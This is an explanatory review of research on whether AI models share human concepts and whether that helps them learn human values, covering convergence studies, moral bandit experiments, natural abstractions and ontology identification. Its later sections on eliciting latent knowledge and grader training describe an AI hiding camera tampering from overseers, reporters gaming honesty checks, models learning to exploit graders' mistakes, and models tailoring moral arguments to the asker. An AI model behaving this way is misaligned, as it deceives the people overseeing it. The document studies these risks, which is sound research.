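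On the new triplets, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better untrained vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the trained ones. A preprint of the study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), suggests that language models probably have the same weakness in broad relations. Next-word prediction mostly trains a model to distinguish words that could plausibly come next, and does little to train it to organise things whose names rarely fit the same place in a sentence. The conjecture is reasonable, but the experiment covers only vision.

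### The convergence hypothesis

If all capable models came to represent the world in the same way, this kind of special training might become unnecessary. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are converging in this way, even when some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions are both traces of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should come to represent it similarly. Training on more tasks rules out representations that suit only a few of them, and a larger model is more likely to reach the best representation.

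Their main evidence compares neighbours. They took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions, found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and each caption's ten nearest in a language model, and counted the overlap:

alignment = average of (neighbours in both lists) / 10

Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks also had more similar representations.

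Most of the dispute since then concerns measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. This happens partly because longer vectors produce more chance similarity. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best score among them is more likely to be high by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

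Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched their images, then measuring how much similarity remained. After allowing for this baseline, they found that the convergence mostly disappeared from measures that compare all the distances at once, but the overlap between nearest neighbours remained. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, in which models come to agree on which items are close together but not on how far apart items are.

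Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the overlap between neighbours shows only coarse agreement. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. With millions of images, the nearest neighbour in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the alignment score, which is the share of neighbours the two models have in common, fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

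That is still far more overlap than expected by chance, and ten neighbours among 15 million is a very strict test. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept a stable score as the collection grew, so the fall reflects differences between images and text as well as the difficulty of the test.

Supporters have replied to parts of this criticism. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend, so they regard convergence in overall structure as an open question. Koepke and colleagues had also found that, among newer language models, stronger ones no longer aligned better with vision models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) traced this partly to Wikipedia's short and noisy captions. With careful descriptions of the images, alignment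 again rose with a language model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam (correlation of 0.66 over 21 models), but not significantly with its skill at mathematics problems.

In the same experiments, a vision model and a language model shared a little over 30 percent of neighbours at best, compared with about 50 percent for two models of the same kind. Some of the gap may be permanent, because a photograph contains details that no caption mentions. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the mismatch is a property of the data and should persist at any scale.

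*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models overwhelming but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what models are converging towards. This disagreement matters for human concepts because models that resemble each other need not resemble people, whose concepts also depend on their bodies and needs. Koepke and colleagues compare models of different kinds to animals that live in the same place but perceive different worlds, like a tick that senses warmth and a bat that hears echoes.

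### Concepts and model size

Researchers have found that larger models fit human reading times less well, but alignment with human concepts shows no clear trend with size. In the study by Shani and colleagues, BERT, a 340-million-parameter model that predicts missing words from the words on both sides, scored 0.60 for matching human categories, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger. Older methods that give each word a single fixed vector did about as well as recent large models. On typicality, too, the type of model mattered more than its size.

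GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 in the word ratings. This might be because of its size or because it had also learned from images, and its developer has not published enough detail to separate the two. The rising trends that Huh and Herbst and their colleagues report concern agreement between models, so they do not show how size affects agreement with people.

Shani and colleagues tracked OLMo, a language model with 7 billion parameters, through 57 copies saved during training. Its match with human categories was near zero after about 4 billion tokens, rose to about 0.45 by roughly 450 billion, and then improved slowly. Oh and Schuler found that surprisals from most Pythia models fit reading times best after about 2 billion tokens. If OLMo resembles Pythia in this respect, its fit to reading times peaks before it begins to learn human categories and declines while it learns them.

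The two results come from different models, so this is only suggestive. Researchers could easily run both tests on the same checkpoints, since those from Pythia and OLMo are available and the psychological data are now digitized. If a model's fit to reading times worsened during training while its match to human categories improved, a poor fit would be little evidence that the model's categories differ from ours.

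### Similar concepts, different use

Two systems can agree on every similarity and still act differently. For example, two foragers might sort mushrooms into the same two groups, but one of them mistakes the poisonous group for the safe one. Their similarity matrices would be identical, because the matrices record how alike the mushrooms are and not which group each forager would eat.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) likewise reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represented their inputs in similar ways but reasoned from them differently. Their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks were more similar to each other than trained ones were (0.864 against 0.612 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). The paper attributes much of the similarity to the networks' common design. Some of the untrained networks'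 high score may also come from the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe.

Systems can also behave alike when their internal representations differ, as in two 2025 studies cited by Koepke and colleagues. A low similarity score therefore does not prove that a system will behave unlike a human.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on philosophy to argue that similarity alone cannot determine what a state represents, and that researchers need to examine how the system uses the state in a task. For the foragers, researchers would watch what they put in the basket. For a model, researchers could change the internal state that stands for "poisonous" and check whether the model's advice about eating the mushroom changes accordingly. They could run the same test on actions such as stealing and borrowing, where a model might group cases as people do but still draw the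 wrong conclusion about what to do.

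## Whether learning human values needs human-like representations

People who think human-like representations matter for learning human values disagree about how much. The strongest claim is that a system cannot learn our values without them. A weaker claim is that they make learning faster and safer. A sceptic can answer that they make no difference in the end, because a system with enough feedback could learn the right response to each situation separately.

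Rane and colleagues defend the strongest claim. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) takes a similar position, arguing that one must be able to process the description of a situation before one can compare or act on a value judgement about it. Most of the experiments test only the weaker claim.

### Why error grows as similarities diverge

Wynn and colleagues begin with a teacher who scores some actions and a student program that has to predict the teacher's scores for new ones. The student uses Gaussian process regression, a method that assumes similar actions get similar scores:

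predicted scores = K*ᵀ × K⁻¹ × y

Here y is the list of scores the teacher has given. K is a table, called a kernel, of how similar the taught actions are to each other, and K* is a table of how similar each new action is to each taught one. With two taught actions that are equally similar to the new one, the formula reduces to:

prediction = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

In an invented example, the teacher scores stealing candy at −40 and stealing a phone at −60, and the student must predict the score for stealing a bicycle. The similarity between the new action and each taught action is c, and the similarity between the two taught actions is d.

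| Student's similarities | c | d | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | 0.6 | 0.5 | −40 | 0 |
| Wrong about the bicycle | 0.3 | 0.5 | −20 | 20 |
| Wrong about the candy and the phone | 0.6 | 0.2 | −50 | 10 |

Both estimates are off by 0.3, but misjudging how the new action relates to the old ones produces twice as much error. Wynn and colleagues derive the same pattern for larger numbers of actions, under simplifying assumptions. The error grows steadily as the similarities diverge, and faster for mistakes in K* than in K.

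They also relate the gap between two tables to their correlation ρ. If both tables have the same average and standard deviation σ, the typical gap is σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ)). A fall in correlation from 1 to 0.5 opens a gap of one standard deviation, and a further fall to 0 adds only 0.4 standard deviations. On this account, most of the damage comes from the first departures from perfect agreement.

The argument measures error against what a student with the teacher's similarities would have predicted, not against what the teacher thinks of the new action. It therefore assumes that people's values follow their sense of similarity. Borrowing a bicycle and stealing one may seem quite similar, yet people judge them very differently, so a student with perfectly human similarities could still misjudge stealing.

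### The bandit experiments

Wynn and colleagues first tested the theory in simulation. They gave 50 imaginary actions moral scores, computed a similarity table from those scores, and then corrupted the table by replacing some of the scores with random ones. In more than 2,300 runs with three learning methods, agents with more corrupted tables made more immoral choices (correlations of −0.70 to −0.80 between alignment and immoral choices). Past a certain amount of corruption, the agents did worse than one that ignored similarities and learned about each action separately. However, the simulation was biased toward the theory, because the uncorrupted table was computed from the same scores that the agents had to learn.

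For the main experiment, Wynn and colleagues adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements. The actions range from paying for a coffee to stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. In one survey, 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were. In another, 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on morality and nine other qualities, and the researchers averaged 20 ratings for each.

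The agent then faced a multi-armed bandit, a standard learning problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of its own pick. Each step went as follows:

1. The program offered 10 actions at random.
2. The agent estimated their scores from its similarity table and past rewards, and picked one, with some randomness so that it also tried actions it was unsure about.
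3. It received a reward close to the average human score and updated its estimates.

A choice with a score below 50 counted as harmful. The agent spent 1,000 steps learning on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 with no further feedback. Its similarity table stayed fixed throughout.

The tables came from twenty language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, and four were versions of GPT prompted to rate the similarity of each pair. No model's similarities closely matched the human ones. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest and GPT-3.5 at only 0.15.

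The next table shows how this correlation related to the agents' results. If the theory is right, the values should be positive in the columns for average score and negative in those for low-scoring choices.

| Quality | Average score while learning | Low-scoring choices while learning | Average score on new actions | Low-scoring choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
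| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Human-like similarities were clearly associated with better choices among new actions, except for difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person to fit any shared sense of similarity. As the theory predicts, similarities between taught and new actions mattered most. For morality, the agreement of these similarities with human ratings correlated at 0.77 with the average score on new actions, compared with 0.50 for similarities among the taught actions.

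The evidence that learning itself was safer is weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, agents with more human-like similarities made slightly more low-scoring choices while they learned. Wynn and colleagues explain that the extra choices scored just under 50, and that these agents made far fewer severely bad choices. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on a different measure from the one they had chosen.

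The paper reports nearly all these correlations as significant at the 0.0001 level, but a correlation of 0.08 among 20 models cannot be that significant. The tests presumably counted repeated runs of the same model as separate data points, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

A model with more human-like similarities may also be better in other ways, which could explain the differences between models. To test this, Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each model's similarity table towards the human one, and the agents' results improved for every model. They also tried a table based only on the number of characters in each description. With the human table, the agent averaged 71 for morality on new actions and made about 18 harmful choices in 1,000, compared with 52 and 438 with the length-based table. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based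 table did better during learning, so human similarities have no general advantage.

These results come from simple agents that take their similarities from a fixed table. When nine chat models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3, played the game directly in text, most made less than one harmful choice on average. The correlation between their alignment and their average score was only 0.10. The models had probably already learned most of these moral judgements in training, so there was little left for human-like similarities to improve.

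### Learning from a few examples

The idea that shared similarities save data comes from earlier work on images. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a teacher who can see a new object and a student who can't. The student asks questions such as whether the object is more like a dog than a chair. If the two see similarities differently, some of the answers will be wrong from the student's point of view. When a share ε of the answers conflicts in this way, each answer carries this many useful bits:

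C = 1 + ε × log₂ ε + (1 − ε) × log₂ (1 − ε)

The student needs 1/C times as many answers as it would with perfect agreement.

| Conflicting answers | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 × |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 × |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 × |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 × |

In the last row, a student who knows that nine answers in ten are reversed can reverse them back. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, with the worst learning at medium alignment.

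Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for this pattern in 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. They tested how well the models learned new image classes from 1 to 80 examples per class, and how well they recognised unusual pictures. The table shows accuracy on the unusual pictures for the five models whose similarities correlated best with people's, the five nearest the average and the five lowest.

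| Pictures | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that mislead most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and statues | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Learning from few examples followed the same order. Across all the models, alignment accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in learning from a single example. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They add that when high alignment can't be achieved, it may be better not to aim for alignment at all.

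I would not rely on that advice, because the theory may not explain why the least aligned models did well. Its explanation applies only to models that disagree with people on more than half of the comparisons, which a model trained on photographs of everyday objects is unlikely to do. In the experiments, all the BEiT models had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so the left side of the U may partly reflect how those models were built.

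### Inferring what someone wants

The argument that shared concepts are a prerequisite relies on a different kind of learning, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching them. The standard method looks for the rewards that would make a person's behaviour sensible, and it assumes that the person knows how their surroundings work.

Rane and colleagues show how this goes wrong. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that Alice wrongly believes is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the door will conclude that she prefers fast food. Their alternative method infers two things at once, what Alice wants and how she thinks the city works:

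P(wants, beliefs about the city | route) ∝ P(route | wants, beliefs) × P(wants, beliefs)

They also derive a limit on how much worse the standard method can do:

gap ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

R is the largest reward, and γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. The mismatch is the largest difference between how the world works and how the person thinks it works. If Alice wrongly thinks a door is locked, the mismatch is 2, its maximum, so with γ = 0.9 the limit on the gap is 180 times R. But no route can earn more than 10 times R in total, so we can't tell from the formula whether the gap is large or small.

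The simulations are more informative. Rane and colleagues turned the story into mazes with shortcuts that some walkers didn't notice. In the hardest case, the walker reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, because the other two required a shortcut the walker didn't notice. The standard method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70 percent identified the right goal, and at least 98 percent did so in the easier cases. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, although each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

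However, the successful method did not share the walker's concepts. Its own model included the shortcuts, and it allowed for the possibility that the walker did not know about them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a system must model people's concepts to infer their values, but not that it must use those concepts in its own reasoning.

### Translation and more feedback

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, build translation into their definition of alignment. A robot carrying a mug might need to represent the angle of the mug and its distance from the owner's laptop, because the owner cares about both. Bobu and colleagues score the robot's representation like this:

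alignment = −(error left after the best linear translation into the person's representation) − λ × (number of dimensions)

The first term penalises a robot for missing something the person cares about. The second, weighted by λ, penalises unnecessary detail, which could lead the robot to rely on accidental patterns. The robot's representation may look nothing like the person's, as long as a simple translation connects them. The translation has to be simple because a complicated one would take too many human answers to learn.

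This standard is looser than the one in the bandit experiments. A linear translation can change which actions lie close together, as in the earlier example of the venomous and harmless snakes. An agent could therefore count as aligned under this definition and still make serious mistakes if it generalised from the similarities in its own representations. It would avoid those mistakes by translating before comparing actions. A sceptic would credit the translation, rather than shared representations, with preventing them.

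Bobu and colleagues also concede much of the argument about feedback. They accept that, with unlimited time, people could demonstrate a task in every possible environment and a large enough network could fit the demonstrations. They reject this approach only because it is impractical. The bandit results are consistent with the same argument. With 1,000 steps and 25 actions, an agent could try each action about 40 times, and human-like similarities mostly affected its average score less than its performance on new actions.

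But feedback covers only the situations people thought to ask about. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that language models trained on enough labelled examples agree strongly with human moral judgements but generalise poorly from one type of text to another. Feedback also comes only after the model has acted, which is too late if the first mistake does lasting harm.

Human-like representations also have drawbacks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that such representations are of little use for problems such as protein folding, and warn that models trained to match human judgements may reflect or even amplify social biases. A system may need to understand prejudice in order to understand people, but it can do so without classifying people in prejudiced ways. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue from humanity's moral record that an AI built to follow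 our preferences might be as likely to cause a disaster as to avert one. Their objection to copying our preferences would apply equally to a system that learned them through unfamiliar concepts.

### How well current models predict moral judgements

Today's models are fairly good at predicting what people consider right, although the result depends on which people and questions researchers choose. This suggests either that learning human values doesn't require human-like representations or that the models already have them.

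Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The human answers came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions. Takemoto measured how strongly nine factors, such as age and the number of people, influenced each model's choices, and computed the distance from the human pattern:

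distance ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.10

A model ten times larger is about 21 percent closer to people, and one a thousand times larger is about twice as close. Size explained half the variation. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

This trend is the opposite of the one for reading times, where larger models match people less well. The comparison is loose because the two sets of models barely overlap and Takemoto mostly used models tuned to follow instructions. Still, it suggests that a model can get better at matching some of people's moral preferences while becoming a worse guide to what they expect when reading.

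*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse for moral judgement too, with newer, more capable models from every major provider differing more from a representative sample of American adults. Most models gave too much weight to moral concerns that liberals emphasise and too little to those conservatives emphasise. The study used one survey of one country, while the Moral Machine attracted volunteers from 233 countries and territories, so their baselines are very different. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found no model that matched survey answers consistently well across countries.

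Average agreement can hide a difference in confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often turn a moderate human preference into an almost fixed rule. If 70 percent of people would spare the younger person, a model that always does so agrees with the majority every time but misrepresents how divided people are.

People and models can also give different reasons for the same moral judgment. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for answers and reasons on 500 moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority answer 88 to 89 percent of the time. In one question, somebody refuses to pay a toll in cash because the car is stolen. The people and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called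 it morally wrong.

The same pattern appeared across questions about excuses. People most often gave irrelevance as the reason for rejecting an excuse (38 percent), while the most common reason in the three commercial models' answers was that it was morally wrong (57 percent). Promise-keeping also came up much less often in the models' answers than in people's. A model that classifies the theft as wrong but doesn't identify the toll as a separate matter might misjudge a case where an excuse's morality and its relevance lead to different answers.

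When people chose among moral principles for the excuse questions, they differed from each other almost as much as they differed from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.27 between two people and 0.24 between a person and a model. The consistent shift towards condemnation is therefore better evidence of a difference between people and models than the low overlap. Machidon and colleagues also caution that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its answer.

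### Natural abstractions

Unfamiliar concepts would be less of a worry if any good predictor of the world ended up with roughly the same concepts as people. In *Alignment By Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this is likely for many concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. His idea resembles the hypothesis that different models converge on similar representations, but it also gives a reason to expect their concepts to resemble ours.

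An abstraction, in this sense, keeps the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it and drops the rest. A tree's height and species make a predictable difference to somebody across the road, but the exact position of each molecule doesn't, because countless other influences drown it out. Tracking trees is therefore useful for a system that has limited memory and has to predict distant things. Wentworth points out that many kinds of neural network have a simple internal signal for trees, although nobody specified one.

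Values are a harder case. Wentworth reasons that "human" is as natural a concept as "tree", and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that systems trained to predict will contain a simple representation of human values. A more modest claim is that they will contain simple representations of only the things people value, such as friends, health and homes. A system could share our concepts of these things and still need to learn how much each one matters to us.

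Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. One agent can be sure that its variable is translatable into the other's terms if the variable meets two conditions:

- Once you know the variable, one part of the world tells you nothing more about another part.
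- You can work out the variable from any single part.

The temperature of a gas meets both conditions. You can measure it from any portion of the gas, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one corner doesn't help you predict the motion of those in another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the two conditions guarantee a translation and that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions do. Small violations of the conditions cause only small errors in the translation.

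The theorem does not show that human values pass the test, and in some situations no variable passes it. Fairness seems likely to fail the second condition, since someone who hears only one side of a dispute often cannot tell whether the outcome was fair. The assumption of equal predictions is also strong. Large language models and human readers predict the next word differently, although they might still agree about the larger events that moral concepts describe.

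### When a model's concepts don't map onto ours

The opposite worry is known as the ontology identification problem. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates it with a machine whose only goal is to make diamond. Suppose the designers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and the machine then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model of the world contains protons and neutrons but no basic thing called a carbon atom, so something has to connect the old goal to the new model. If this is hard for diamond, it should be harder for kindness, which seems more difficult to define.

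The Alignment Research Center (ARC) regards the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty in a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a system that predicts what security cameras will show if a plan is carried out. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The system's internal state may reflect this, but people watching the predicted video can't see the tampering.

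One could train a second program, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions about it. People can check its answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates the internal state accurately and one that predicts what a human watching the video would say would both do well. Their answers would differ only when the human would be fooled, which is when a correct answer matters most.

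The obvious remedies have flaws. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the internal state, but a reporter could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Favouring the simplest reporter may not work either, because an honest reporter may have to be complicated if the system it translates is very large, as the discussion in *implications of automated ontology identification* notes.

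The same discussion contains a more hopeful point, that people and some programs can learn concepts reliably from very few examples. Natural abstractions would explain this, because the learner would already have the concept and only need to name it. There is some evidence of this for morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could read categories such as care or fairness from the middle layers of language models with a simple linear formula. But they could check the result only on cases that people had already labelled, while ARC's worry is about cases that people can't label correctly.

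### Understanding values and acting on them

A system can represent human values accurately and have no tendency to act on them. A con artist needs to know what the victim cares about, and understanding it better makes the con more effective. Sharing human concepts would make such a system more capable without making it safer.

The 70 percent estimate in *Alignment By Default* is only for the chance that a system will contain a simple representation of human values. Training the system on data about what people want is a separate, later step. Any such data is an imperfect stand-in for their values, for instance because graders can be mistaken or deceived. The system might use its representation of human values to predict the grades, which would be the good outcome. It might instead learn to predict the graders, including their mistakes, and then aim for whatever they would approve.

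Wentworth gives the good outcome about a 10 percent chance overall, and a 10 to 20 percent chance if the representation exists. For that outcome, the data would have to be accurate enough to point towards human values but too noisy to reveal how the graders work. By these estimates, getting a system to use the right concepts is much harder than getting it to have them.

Better representations could help or hurt at this step. Training may be more likely to use a representation of human values if a simple one is available, but a model that understands people well also understands graders well. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* mentions related earlier findings that models sometimes endorse a principle in general but judge particular cases against it, and that they adapt their moral arguments to the apparent identity of the person asking.

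The bandit experiments cannot distinguish understanding human moral judgements from being motivated by them, because the agents were rewarded for following human moral scores. Even the chat models had instructions to get the highest reward. Researchers could distinguish the two by reversing the scores, so that harmful actions earned the highest reward. A model that only understood the judgements would soon recognise the pattern and choose the harmful actions, while a model that was also motivated by them would accept a lower reward or refuse to play.
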